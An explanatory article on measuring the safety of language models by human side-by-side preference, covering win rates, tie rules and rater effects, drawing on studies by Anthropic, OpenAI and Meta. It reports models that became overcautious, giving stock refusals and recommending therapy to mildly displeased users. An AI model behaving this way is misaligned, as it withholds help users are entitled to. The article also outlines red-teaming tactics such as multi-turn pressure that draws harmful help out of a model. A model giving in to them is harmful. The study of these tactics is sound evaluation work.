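# Comparing safety-tuned language models by human preference: win rates, Elo ratings and their reliability

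## Safety-tuned models and why people compare them side by side

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that have had further training. Safety tuning is the part of that training meant to prevent harmful output, such as working instructions for a weapon, abuse or a stranger's private data. To check whether a round of safety tuning has worked, developers often compare two versions of a model side by side. A rater, who may be a crowdworker, an expert or an ordinary user, reads a prompt and a response from each version, then picks the response that is safer, less harmful or simply better. A version's win rate is the share of these choices it receives.

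### What safety tuning changes

Researchers call the model being tested a policy. The word comes from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), where a policy is a rule that maps a situation to an action. For a language model, the situation is the conversation so far, x, and the action is a response, y. The policy is therefore a probability distribution, π(y | x), which gives the probability of each possible response to that conversation.

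Two checkpoints, or saved states, of one model are therefore two policies, and so is one set of weights under two different settings. A win rate applies to a specific policy, including its settings, rather than to a brand name. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early study from the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) placed fourteen sample conversations before a model's input to make it behave like a polite assistant. They also trained the effect of those conversations into the weights of a second version, which no longer needed to see them, and compared the two. Raters preferred the version with the visible conversations about 53% of the time. The way a program draws words from the distribution can also matter. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022)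 found that their models' ratings were closer together than the 2021 ratings of similar models. The main difference they identified was that they had switched off a setting that excludes unlikely words.

Safety tuning shifts probability from harmful responses to safe ones. Developers have several ways of doing this and usually combine them.

Human preference feedback is the oldest safety-tuning method in use. People choose between pairs of responses, a second model (the preference model) learns to give the chosen response the higher score, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. In AI feedback, a language model does part of the judging, using written principles; Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, is the best-known example. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, describes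 AI feedback as a variant of preference training that needs less human labelling. It also describes two OpenAI methods that use a written safety policy. Rule-Based Rewards breaks the policy into clauses and gives the model feedback on each, while deliberative alignment trains the model to reason over the policy's text before it answers.

Refusal training is a cruder method that teaches a model to comply with permitted prompts and decline forbidden ones. Its weakness is that the sorting depends on what the user seems to intend. Yuan and colleagues show this with o3, a refusal-trained OpenAI model. It answered in full when a dry technical request asked for the electrical values needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but gave a one-line refusal when a request for the same information opened more bluntly. OpenAI's replacement, safe-completion training, rewards the most helpful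 response that the safety policy permits, which may be general guidance with the working details left out. *ALTSTEER* (2026) places such methods within a wider move in research from bare refusals towards safe and informative responses, although its own technique keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and alternatives.

The safety-tuning method affects any later comparison because it shapes the responses raters see. A model with heavy refusal training produces many evasive responses, which avoid harm by not engaging. A rater comparing one of these with a careful partial answer has to decide what safety means before judging which model is safer.

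### What "helpful" and "harmless" mean

Askell and colleagues proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear, concise and efficient attempt at the task, asks for missing details and redirects ill-informed requests. A harmless assistant avoids offensive and discriminatory language and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences. It also politely declines to help with dangerous acts and ideally recognises disguised requests for such help. They added that which behaviour counts as harmful, and how harmful it is, varies between people and cultures and depends on who is using the assistant and where.

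Bai and colleagues chose not to define "helpful" or "harmless". They let crowdworkers interpret the words themselves, and collected separate sets of choices for helpfulness and harmlessness. They mostly set honesty aside because they thought other techniques might suit it better than human feedback. They had reason to think so, since their crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work, despite being told that lying is not helpful.

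Helpfulness and harmlessness had to be judged separately because the two goals conflict. The most helpful answer to someone planning a bank robbery is also the most harmful one. When Bai and colleagues trained a preference model mainly on one kind of judgment and tested it on the other, it scored far below chance because it tended to pick the wrong response. A preference model trained on a mixture of both learned to reward help in ordinary cases and polite refusal in harmful ones. Readers therefore need to know which quality was judged before they can interpret a win rate.

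Studies also define "safe" differently, so two studies can both report a safer model but have measured different things. Yuan and colleagues had reviewers rate safety strictly as the risk of enabling harm. A racist joke that enables no harm could pass under this definition, but it counts against a response under the 2021 definition.

### A choice instead of a score

The alternative to comparison is absolute judgment, in which a rater or a program grades a single response or labels it safe or unsafe. Google trained LaMDA, a dialogue model from the same period as Bai and colleagues' work, on absolute ratings of this kind. The share of a policy's responses labeled unsafe is its violation rate.

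Grading requires raters to share a scale. Suppose two people grade the same pair of responses from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), and a study counts 2 and above as safe. A strict rater gives the responses 1 and 2, and a lenient rater gives them 2 and 3. They disagree about whether the first response is safe, but both would choose the second, and a direct comparison captures that agreement. Comparisons also suit judgments that people can make but cannot easily write down, and Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to have its largest advantage there.

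Side-by-side comparisons can also separate models that score almost the same on absolute tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test of GPT-5's reasoning version and o3 on requests about violence that used known tricks for getting past a model's refusals. Automated graders found no policy violation in 99.9% of GPT-5's responses and 99.2% of o3's, which left almost no room for a measurable difference. When security experts probed the same two models about planning violent attacks and compared the responses, they judged GPT-5's safer 65.1% of the time. The two tests used different prompts, so the format cannot fully explain the clearer difference, but OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that its older standard test had become too easy to detect small changes in safety.

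Comparing models side by side reveals a difference only if the raters can perceive it. Askell and colleagues found that ratings rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then barely changed between 13 and 52 billion. They thought the raters, who had brief instructions and a reason to finish quickly, had missed a real difference in capability between the two largest models.

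Side-by-side comparison gives only a relative result. If two responses both explain how to carry out an attack, a rater asked for the safer one will choose the one with fewer specifics, and its model gets a win even though both responses are unsafe. A model can also lose most comparisons while doing nothing wrong, because its rival phrases refusals more kindly. Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by collecting both relative and absolute judgments in one study of prompts about illicit behaviour. Reviewers found GPT-5's reasoning version more helpful than o3 in 56% of comparisons and less helpful in 32%, with the rest tied. They also graded each response for safety on its own, and rated 90% of GPT-5's responses safe against 85% of o3's. About one in ten responses from the preferred model therefore still struck reviewers as unsafe, which a win rate could not have shown.

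### From contractors to public votes

Askell and colleagues ran about 6,000 head-to-head comparisons in which contractors talked with two models at once. The researchers shuffled the models' positions and slowed the faster model to match the slower one, so that contractors couldn't identify a model by its position or speed. They then fitted Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, to the win rates. Contractors chose the more helpful and honest response, so this first round measured general quality more than safety.

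A few months later, Bai and colleagues extended the format to harm by asking crowdworkers to provoke bad behaviour and compare the responses. Models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke than models trained to be both helpful and harmless, which stayed very helpful. The researchers used the same kind of comparison to train the models and to rank them, and they added the data from their ranking tests to the training set. A high win rate is therefore less surprising than it looks, because a model trained to please a group of crowdworkers ought to do well when that group votes. Crowdworkers preferred the final model to professional writers about 57% of the time, a result that Bai and colleagues told readers to treat with caution.

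Starting in 2023, public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena let anyone with a web browser compare models side by side. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models respond, and the visitor votes. Visitors choose their own prompts and judge the responses by their own standards, so the votes reflect overall preference, which may include safety but doesn't measure it separately.

Developers also adopted side-by-side comparisons for system cards, the documents they publish with a model to describe how they tested it. The 65.1% figure for GPT-5 comes from one such comparison. OpenAI recruited 25 red teamers (people who attack a model to expose its failures) with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement or security, and had them question GPT-5 and o3 in parallel without knowing which was which.

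### Human comparisons in the system cards of 2026

OpenAI's 2026 system cards rely on absolute rates to evaluate harmful content. The main metric in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is the share of responses that do not break the relevant content policy. On deliberately difficult prompts, GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 for harassment and 0.993 for nonviolent illicit behaviour. To estimate what ordinary users would meet, OpenAI took recent conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. The estimated violation rate for harassment was 0.056% of conversation turns, or about one in 1,800. Human raters could hardly read enough conversations to measure a rate that low, which is the clearest reason to automate the grading.

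Absolute labels also allow a kind of comparison in which no rater has to choose between responses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares the new model with its predecessor on the same prompts using McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts where the two received different verdicts. The new model was significantly worse in two categories, falling from 0.867 to 0.703 on gore and from 0.857 to 0.806 on sexual content. A single win rate over all prompts could have hidden both declines. These scores are for the model alone, and for sexual content OpenAI adds a further safeguard between the model and the user.

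OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) follows the same pattern, with a "safe completion rate" as the main measure for harmful requests. It also reports a head-to-head win rate, but this tests the realism of a simulator rather than safety, and the judge is another language model. OpenAI reran old coding tasks in the simulator and asked the judge which of two transcripts was genuine. The judge picked the simulated transcript 42.6% of the time.

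Safety evaluation still relies heavily on people. Human red teamers supply many of the hardest prompts, and researchers investigate results that seem wrong. When GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate, down from 0.943 for the previous model, OpenAI investigated and traced the score to requests for translations of hateful text, which its policy allows. An automated grader can repeat the same mistake across a huge number of responses, and human comparison provides an outside check. Yuan and colleagues had a language model grade four responses from each model to about 9,000 prompts. They then had people judge responses to 2,000 prompts from the same pool, deliberately without showing them OpenAI's policy. The human and automated judgments agreed in direction, which is stronger evidence than either alone.

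This evidence cannot be expressed as a percentage split between human and automated evaluation, because system cards mix violation rates, counts of flagged incidents and findings from outside testers, which have no common unit. Three cards from OpenAI also do not show what Anthropic or Google does. Nor do they show that OpenAI has changed its approach, since it was already using language models to grade disallowed content in the 2025 GPT-5 card, which also included work by 25 red teamers.

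Readers therefore see human win rates alongside other evidence, and how much they can rely on them depends on what the raters were asked, how certain the number is, and whether preference tracks safety. The raters behind the 65.1% figure judged which response was safer in conversations about violent attacks, so it doesn't measure safety on hate speech or self-harm. OpenAI gives a 95% interval of 63.7% to 66.5%, which is narrow for a result based on the judgment of 25 people. OpenAI also attributes the result partly to how much detail each model's responses contained. Less detail is a fair sign of safety in a response to someone planning an attack, but not in a response to someone who needs to know what to do about an overdose.

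## How a safety comparison is set up

Before comparing two models, the people running the test have to decide where the prompts come from, what to ask the raters, how to treat close calls and who the raters will be. Each choice can change which model wins. The interface that Bai and colleagues built in 2022 involves most of these choices, and later studies reused it with changes that show the effects of some of them.

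### One interface, step by step

A crowdworker writes the first message in a chat with an AI assistant. In the helpfulness version of the task, the worker asks for advice, information or help with any text-only task. In the red-teaming version, the worker tries to make the assistant say obnoxious, offensive or harmful things, or help with a harmful plan.

The worker then sees two responses, A and B, which may come from the same model or different ones. In the helpfulness version, the worker picks the more helpful and honest response, and in the red-teaming version, the more harmful one. The buttons also record how strong the preference is. Bai and colleagues asked workers on the helpfulness task to press a button near the middle when the two responses were equally good or bad.

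The chosen response becomes part of the conversation, the worker writes another message, and two new responses appear. A typical conversation contains about four comparisons. To rank two models, the researchers have each model supply one response at every turn and count how often workers choose each model's responses.

The researchers dropped every comparison in which the worker had expressed the weakest possible preference. They counted each of the rest as one win, however strong the preference, and the data contained no ties. The first batch held about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 from red teaming.

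### Who writes the prompts

In a live test like this one, workers write each message in reply to what the models have just produced. Bai and colleagues encouraged workers to use this freedom, for example by thanking the assistant for bank-robbery tips it had supposedly given the day before and then asking for more. Live attackers can find weaknesses that nobody thought to include in a fixed list of prompts. However, every conversation is different, so a model's result depends partly on how hard its raters pushed.

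A fixed set of prompts gives every model the same requests and lets other researchers repeat the test, but the winner then depends on how the set was compiled. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a study from Peking University, combined prompts written for 14 categories of harm, prompts from public datasets and a tenth of the prompts from the team's own red teaming. The red teamers had attacked the latest version of the team's own model. Prompts found this way are likely to be harder for the model they were used to attack than for its rivals.

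Changing the proportion of harmful to innocent requests can be enough to reverse which model wins. Suppose raters choose the better response overall, and a cautious model wins 70% of comparisons on harmful requests but only 30% on innocent requests that sound alarming. If harmful requests make up 80% of the set, the cautious model wins 62% of all comparisons. If they make up 20%, it wins 38%. Yuan and colleagues drew their prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, which brings the test closer to actual use, but they selected safety-related prompts and limited the human evaluation to illicit behaviour.

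### The wording of the question

Raters find it harder to follow an instruction to choose the less harmful of two responses than one to choose the more harmful, even though both should produce the same winner. In early trials, Bai and colleagues asked workers to provoke harmful behaviour and then choose the least harmful response. This combination confused some workers and often led to errors in the data. Choosing the more harmful response fitted better with the task of provoking harm.

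Raters also need to know what counts as harm. Bai and colleagues advised their regular workers to treat factual errors, or at least confident ones, as harmful. A polite response that confidently states something false could therefore lose a harmlessness comparison in their study. Under Yuan and colleagues' narrower definition, it would lose only if the falsehood could help someone cause harm.

The best evidence on the wording of instructions to workers comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a later study by an overlapping team at Anthropic. In the earlier work, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests, so the trained model often gave stock refusals to sensitive questions and could then remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. For the new comparison tests, the researchers told workers to prefer the more thoughtful and open response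 whenever both were similarly harmless.

This rule only breaks ties, but it can decide the result if ties are common. Suppose an evasive model is compared with a more forthcoming one 100 times. In 30 comparisons the forthcoming model produces something harmful and loses. In the other 70 both responses are harmless. Without the rule, if raters tend to see a refusal as the safest response and choose it in 50 of those 70 cases, the evasive model wins 80 comparisons in total. If the rule cuts those 50 wins to 10, the evasive model wins only 40, and the forthcoming model ranks higher on "harmlessness" even though it produced all 30 harmful responses.

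Bai, Kadavath and colleagues saw a shift in this direction when they compared a model trained only to be helpful with one trained to be both helpful and harmless. The two models' harmlessness ratings were much closer together than in the earlier study. The researchers thought the new instruction had raised the helpful model's score and lowered the other's. They had also switched to workers from a different company, Surge AI, and trained the new models from improved base models, so the wording may not account for the whole change.

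A second result from the same study is harder to explain by a change of workers. As training continued, the harmlessness rating of the helpful-and-harmless model fell. The researchers also trained a language model to predict, on an absolute scale from 0 to 4, how successful a human attacker would claim to have been at provoking harm. They used it to score 256 responses to each of 64 hand-picked prompts, and by this measure the model became less harmful as training continued. The researchers suspected that the model was becoming more evasive, and workers following the new instruction would have penalised that.

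Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) found the same conflict between the two measures in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They trained three models from the same starting point. One followed an ordinary constitution, a list of written principles about harm. The other two learned from principles that amounted to doing what is best for humanity, and only one of these also had training data on helpfulness. The model without helpfulness data became steadily less useful. For example, when asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, it said such questions were beyond it and recommended human experts.

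Crowdworkers rated this model, after 250 steps of training, as harmless as the one with the ordinary constitution, but its harmlessness rating dropped with further training. Kundu and colleagues attributed the drop to their instruction to workers to punish evasiveness when both responses were harmless. The same model appeared to be the most harmless of the three by the absolute harmfulness score.

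The two measures also differ in that the ratings came from people in live conversations, while the absolute scores came from an automated judge and a fixed set of prompts. Still, the instruction is the most direct explanation for a pattern that appeared in both studies. The instruction is sensible because an assistant that explains its objection is more transparent and useful than one that shuts down the conversation. But it makes the number labeled "harmlessness" partly a measure of helpfulness, so a reader who sees only the label will misunderstand a low score.

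### One question or two

Dai and colleagues tried to measure helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Their crowdworkers first labelled each response safe or unsafe, and a response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 harm categories, which ranged from hate speech to animal abuse. The workers then ranked the responses to each prompt once for each quality. In the study's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. A well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness, and a refusal that mentions the legal consequences ranks higher for harmlessness. If researchers ask only which response is better, each rater has to weigh the two qualities against each other, so raters who agree about both can still choose different responses.

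Dai and colleagues compared separate judgments of helpfulness and safety with a single overall preference, which they had workers give for responses from the first round of training. Agreement between workers was 61.65% on overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when judged separately. The researchers inspected a tenth of the work and approved at least 90% of the separate judgments but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

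They also trained a model on the combined preferences. It became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than that of the model trained on separate judgments. The training methods also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the question workers were asked. The gains in agreement are more direct evidence, but they are modest and come from selected workers. About 200 people applied, and the team kept the 70 who matched at least 90% of the researchers' own answers on a test. Early consultations showed that workers might struggle to separate helpfulness from harmlessness, so the team wrote a guide to explain the distinction.

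Asking about helpfulness and harmlessness separately also shows where a model has improved. Dai and colleagues compared their starting model, Alpaca-7B, with Beaver-v3, the model they had after three rounds of training. In the human evaluation, Beaver-v3 gained 364 Elo points on helpfulness and 238 on harmlessness. By the usual conversion, it would win about 89% of helpfulness comparisons against Alpaca-7B and 80% of harmlessness comparisons. When GPT-4 was the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points, so the larger improvement was in harmlessness instead of helpfulness. Workers' safety labels gave an absolute measure, with the share of harmful responses falling from 53.08% to 2.45%.

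### Ties and weak preferences

Researchers can force every rater to choose, allow ties, or collect the strength of each preference and discard the weak ones, as Bai and colleagues did. Discarding weak preferences removes some guesses, but it can also change the winner. Suppose model A wins 55 of 100 comparisons, 30 clearly and 25 by the weakest margin, while model B wins 35 clearly and 10 by the weakest margin. A leads 55 to 45 when every choice counts, but B leads 35 to 30 without the weakest preferences. Either result could be useful, though B's lead in clear wins may matter more in a safety test.

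If raters can call a tie, they need a shared idea of how similar two responses must be to count as equal. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a study of safety training in several languages, compared an automated judge with native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese on roughly 100 pairs per language. When neither the judge nor the person called a tie, they chose the same response 88% to 93% of the time. The study concludes that they disagreed only about whether a pair was a tie or a win, which slightly overstates the result, since they chose opposite winners in the other 7% to 12% of these cases. Ties were still the main source of disagreement, so a stricter or looser definition of a tie could noticeably change a win rate.

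The headline number may also combine ties with wins. *SEDATE* (2026) tested a method for making responses safer in seven languages against the strongest alternative, a prompt that asks the model to be safe. Annotators saw 70 pairs, ten per language, and judged safety and coherence separately. The new method was "at least as safe" on 76% of prompts and lost on the other 24%, but the 76% doesn't separate wins from ties. The two methods would be almost level with 26% wins and 50% ties, while the new one would be well ahead with 70% wins and 6% ties.

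### Blinding and order

A rater who knows which model wrote a response may judge the developer's reputation instead of the text. Other clues can remain even when the names are hidden. Some of the systems that Bai and colleagues tested wrote several responses and had a preference model select the best, and workers noticed that these systems were slower. A distinctive style of refusal could also identify a model, and researchers can't remove that clue without changing the response they want to test.

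A response's position affects how undecided raters vote. If people choose the left-hand response 55% of the time when they see no difference, a model that always appears on the left will beat an identical copy by 55% to 45%. Random placement prevents this by giving each model the favoured position about half the time. Raters can still choose by position, though, and those votes add noise.

The order of the questions may also affect the answers. Yuan and colleagues had reviewers grade the safety of each response before comparing the two for helpfulness. A reviewer who has just marked a response unsafe may be reluctant to call it the more helpful one, even if it answers the request in full. Asking about helpfulness first could make reviewers reluctant to mark the response they preferred as unsafe.

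### Which response continues the conversation

In a test with several turns, one of the two responses has to be added to the conversation history that both models receive on the next turn. In the red-teaming version of the 2022 interface, this was always the response the worker judged more harmful. Bai and colleagues chose this rule so that workers could fully exploit a model's weaknesses.

The rule can put a model in a situation that it would not have reached alone. For example, one model might refuse a request for help with a burglary while the other offers a few tips. If the tips enter the conversation and the worker asks for more detail, both models continue from a history in which the assistant has already cooperated. A model that is good at refusing first requests but tends to stay consistent with earlier turns may then give in and lose, though it might have won if the refusal had entered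 the history instead.

The rule also affected the models that Anthropic trained on the data. Beyond the first turn, the conversations contained few examples of a good reply to a harmful request, so the models learned what to avoid but not how to respond well. Early versions overreacted to anything remotely sensitive, such as by recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", their informal name for a model that could explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. They recommended that other developers let workers mostly choose responses that move the conversation in a better direction.

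Dai and colleagues tested single replies, so every model answered the same prompt with no earlier conversation. This method can't detect a model that responds safely at first but gives in after several turns of pressure.

### Sampling settings

A language model can produce many responses to one prompt, and its settings affect which ones raters see. The temperature setting controls how much the choice of words varies. At a temperature of 0, the program always picks the most likely next word, and at 1 it draws words according to the model's probabilities.

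Bai and colleagues turned off top-p sampling, which excludes unlikely words, because people preferred their trained models' responses without it. This was presumably because the models had been trained without it. They used the same setting for the earlier models in the comparison. Identical settings can be unfair, since one model may do best at a setting that makes another do worse. The alternative is to test each model at the setting its users will get, which answers a more practical question but mixes the effect of training with the effect of the setting.

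The number of responses per prompt also matters. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in one of every 50 responses to a prompt. A rater who sees one response will most likely see a safe one, and the model may win the comparison. *Constitutional AI* averaged its automated harmfulness score over 256 responses per prompt, too many for human raters to score at a reasonable cost. Human comparisons are therefore better at capturing a model's typical behaviour than its rare failures.

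### Crowdworkers or experts

Bai and colleagues recruited workers in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the freelance site Upwork. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the early data. The researchers selected regular workers for the quality and variety of their writing and did not check how well they chose between responses. They later found that their own choices matched the workers' only about 63% of the time. A separate, larger group received mainly red-teaming tasks, so the people who judged harm were not quite the same as those who judged helpfulness. A difference between a model's helpfulness and harm ratings may therefore partly reflect a difference between the two groups.

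Crowdworkers can recognise an insult or a plain refusal, but they may not notice that a medical answer gives a dangerous dose or that instructions for an attack would fail. An expert who notices such errors could reverse the crowdworkers' verdict on which response is safer. For this reason, OpenAI recruited people with security backgrounds to compare GPT-5 and o3 on attack planning.

Using expert raters doesn't make up for asking them a vague question, however. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) analysed 26,804 choices by clinicians, who picked the better of two medical responses without knowing which models had written them. The data came from a platform with more than 736 contributing clinicians in over 28 countries, and covered 13 models and 76 specialties. Clinicians had also scored responses on separate criteria, including some critical to safety. The study compares these scores with the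 choices and concludes that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. Like crowdworkers, clinicians asked to pick the better response can consider clarity and completeness as well as risk.

### The safe-completions evaluation

Yuan and colleagues ran two human comparisons to test OpenAI's safe-completion training. The first compared o3 with GPT-5's reasoning version, which shows what users would experience, but these released models differ in many ways besides their safety training. The second gives better evidence about the training method because it compared two experimental models that OpenAI had built in the same way, except that one had refusal training and the other had safe-completion training.

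Three to five people with a strong record in knowledge work reviewed each pair of responses independently, without model names and in random order. They first graded each response as unsafe (0), borderline unsafe (1), borderline safe (2) or safe (3). They then chose the more helpful response or declared a tie. Finally, they chose the response that better balanced being helpful with not facilitating harm. The researchers allowed but discouraged ties on this last question, and asked reviewers to explain their choices in writing.

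| Human judgment | Refusal-trained (experimental) | Safe-completion (experimental) | o3 | GPT-5 reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses graded 2 or 3 | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Average safety grade | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
| Helpfulness win rate, ties not counted as wins | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

In the experimental pair, the models barely differed on safety, but the safe-completion model won far more often on helpfulness. In both comparisons, reviewers were also much more likely to prefer the safe-completion model on balance. If the researchers had asked only the balance question, a reader might have taken the result as evidence of a large gain in safety, when most of the difference between the experimental models was in helpfulness. In the separate grades, the share of responses graded 0, the lowest grade, fell by a third in the experimental pair and by half between o3 and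 GPT-5.

The automated grader favoured the same models as the human reviewers, but it measured helpfulness differently. It scored each response from 1 to 4 and averaged only the responses it had rated safe. The human reviewers compared every pair, so a response could win on helpfulness because it included dangerous detail.

The grader's results were also separated by the user's apparent intent. By the grader's measure, safe-completion training in the experimental pair improved safety mainly on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and safety declined slightly on openly malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. The human figures could not show this difference because they combined benign, dual-use and malicious prompts, and an average over all three can rise while the result for one of them falls.

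### One pair, four questions

Suppose a user complains that a neighbour's dog barks all night and asks what to put in its food to make it sleep. One model just refuses. The other declines to name a drug or dose, warns that human sedatives can kill a dog, and suggests keeping a record of the noise, speaking to the owner and contacting the local council. A reasonable rater could answer four versions of the question as follows.

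| Question | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which response is more harmful? (no ties) | The refusal wins | Only the partial answer contains anything to object to, since a malicious reader could misuse its warning. |
| Which response is safer? (ties allowed) | Tie | Neither response gives usable instructions, and the risk from the warning is too small to matter. |
| Which is more harmless or, if they are equal, less evasive? | The partial answer wins | The rater sees no real difference in harm, so the rule about evasiveness decides. |
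| Which better balances helpfulness and avoiding harm? | The partial answer wins | It protects the dog and gives the user something to do about the noise. |

In a test containing only such pairs, the refusing model would win nearly every comparison if raters had to pick the more harmful response, and almost none if they judged the balance. If they judged safety and could call a tie, its win rate would depend on how the researchers counted ties.

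## What a win rate says and what it leaves out

A win rate is an average over prompts, raters and sampled responses. For policies A and B, it can be written as

W(A, B) = E[ s(r, x, y_A, y_B) ]

Here x is a prompt, y_A and y_B are the two policies' responses to it, and r is a rater. The score s is 1 if the rater chooses A's response and 0 if they choose B's; ties need a separate rule. E is the average over every prompt, rater and response that the test could have drawn. Researchers estimate this average from the comparisons they collect. The preference margin is the distance between the win rate and one half, so a policy that wins 65% of comparisons has a margin of 15 percentage points.

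### How raters and prompts enter the average

A win rate describes the preferences of one group of raters, and a different group can change it by about ten points. In its system card for o3-mini, a small reasoning model, OpenAI (2025) had red teamers question o3-mini, o1 and GPT-4o in parallel without knowing which was which. Three groups then judged which responses were safer: the red teamers who had held the conversations, other red teamers, and a data-labelling company. The red teamers who had held the conversations gave o3-mini a win rate of 73.3% over GPT-4o, compared with 83.1% from the other red teamers and 82.4% from the labelling company. OpenAI estimated all three figures with the same statistical model instead of a simple count, so the gap probably comes from the raters.

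A win rate weights each topic by how often it appears in the test. About 14.2% of the conversations in that test concerned bioterrorism and 2.5% concerned hate speech, so a model's behaviour on bioterrorism had more than five times as much influence on the result. These shares reflect what the red teamers chose to try, not how often users ask about either subject or how much damage a bad answer would do.

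OpenAI also left out every conversation in which the raters saw nothing unsafe, so the win rate measures only how often a model looks safer when at least one model has failed. Suppose red teamers hold 1,000 conversations, 50 contain something unsafe, and one model looks safer in 30 of those 50. Its win rate is 60%. If both models improve until only 10 conversations contain anything unsafe, an 80% drop, and the same model looks safer in 6 of them, its win rate is still 60%.

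### Three ways to count a tie

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of responses, and policy A wins 50, loses 30 and ties 20. Three simple rules give three win rates.

| Rule | Calculation for A | A's win rate | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the ties | 50 / (50 + 30) | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Count a tie as half a win | (50 + 10) / 100 | 60% | 40% |
| Count a tie as no win | 50 / 100 | 50% | 30% |

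Dropping ties shows which policy raters favour when they see a difference. Counting a tie as half a win keeps all the comparisons, so frequent ties pull the result towards 50%. If t is the share of ties, the preference margin under this rule is (1 − t) times the margin with ties dropped. In the example, 0.8 × 12.5 points gives 10 points.

Counting a tie as no win shows how often A is strictly better, but 50% no longer means that the policies are evenly matched. Here A has won 20 more comparisons than it has lost, and a reader who sees only "50%" will miss that. More elaborate methods use a statistical model that gives ties their own probability.

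A win rate reported without the tie rate can make a narrow lead look like a heavy defeat. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its openly released models of that name, reports a human evaluation in which the largest Llama 2 chat model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT on prompts that tested helpfulness, and tied 31.5%. ChatGPT won the remaining 32.5%, so Llama 2 was slightly ahead, with a win rate of 51.8% if a tie counts as half a win and 52.6% if ties are excluded.

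The tie rule also makes two of OpenAI's safety results hard to compare. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reports that red teamers rated o1 safer than GPT-4o 60% of the time. The exact shares were 59.75% for o1, 28.48% for GPT-4o and 11.76% for ties, so the 60% figure counts ties as non-wins. Splitting the ties evenly would raise o1's win rate to 65.6%. In the GPT-5 test, the two models' shares, 65.1% and 34.9%, add up to 100%, so OpenAI either had no ties, dropped them or divided them. GPT-5's apparently clearer win, 65.1% against o1's 60%, may therefore come entirely from the tie rule.

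Ties matter most when both models are nearly always safe. *SHARD* (2026), a study of training methods meant to keep models both safe and helpful, compared variants of its methods with and without written safety guidelines. More than 97% of its harmlessness comparisons were ties. If a test of 1,000 prompts produces 975 ties, 16 wins and 9 losses, the win rate is 64% when ties are excluded, about the same as GPT-5's win rate against o3, and 50.4% when ties count as half-wins. Both numbers are correct, but the 64% should be reported along with the number of comparisons it is based on, which is 25.

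### Win rate and violation rate

The violation rate is the share of a policy's responses judged unsafe. It involves only one policy, so it doesn't change when a researcher chooses a weaker policy for comparison.

One model can clearly beat another even when both have the same violation rate, including 0% or 100%, because raters may prefer a kinder refusal or vaguer instructions. In the o1 test, OpenAI found that red teamers sometimes preferred GPT-4o because its refusals explained more, while some of o1's were terse and left out useful resources.

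Even when two models' violation rates differ, the win rate may be hard to predict from them. In the human grades that Yuan and colleagues collected, reviewers marked about 10% of GPT-5's responses and 15% of o3's as unsafe. Suppose that o3 failed on every prompt where GPT-5 failed, and on another 5% as well. Both models would then be safe on 85% of prompts and unsafe on 10%. Raters who always choose a safe response over an unsafe one would prefer GPT-5 on the other 5%. The remaining 95% of comparisons would depend on finer differences, so GPT-5's win rate on safety could be anything from 5% to 100% with the same violation rates.

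Finer differences decide almost all of raters' choices between safer models. For *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), three annotators judged six models' responses to 939 risky prompts and settled their disagreements by discussion. They found 3 harmful responses from the smallest Llama 2 model, 14 from ChatGPT and 85 from ChatGLM2, the worst of the six. Llama 2 or ChatGPT therefore gave a harmful response to at most 17 of the prompts, so raters comparing these two models side by side would have chosen between two harmless responses at least 98% of the time.

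A model can win a comparison and still be dangerous. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers for robots that look after patients, and measured how often each would carry out harmful instructions. Violation rates ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. All 17 Llama models were above 60%, so the winner of a comparison among them would still comply with most of the harmful instructions.

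Preference scores and failure rates can also diverge when the same group of people supplies both. In the clinical data of *Preferred, Not Safer*, clinicians preferred GPT-OSS 120B most but gave it a failing mark for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings. They gave DeepSeek-Chat, third in the preference ranking, a failing mark in 5.0%. The models did not all face the same cases, so these figures can't show which is safer, but a reader could not have worked out the failure rate from the preference score.

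### Llama 2's absolute safety scores

*Llama 2* reports that Meta collected about 2,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe responses, made up of 1,351 single messages and 623 longer conversations. For its main human safety evaluation of the model, Meta had three people rate each response on a five-point scale instead of using a win rate. A 1 meant a severe safety violation and a 2 meant a mild or moderate one. Ratings of 3, 4 and 5 all meant the response was safe, with higher ratings for more helpful and generally better responses. Meta counted a violation if at least two of the three raters gave a 1 or a 2.

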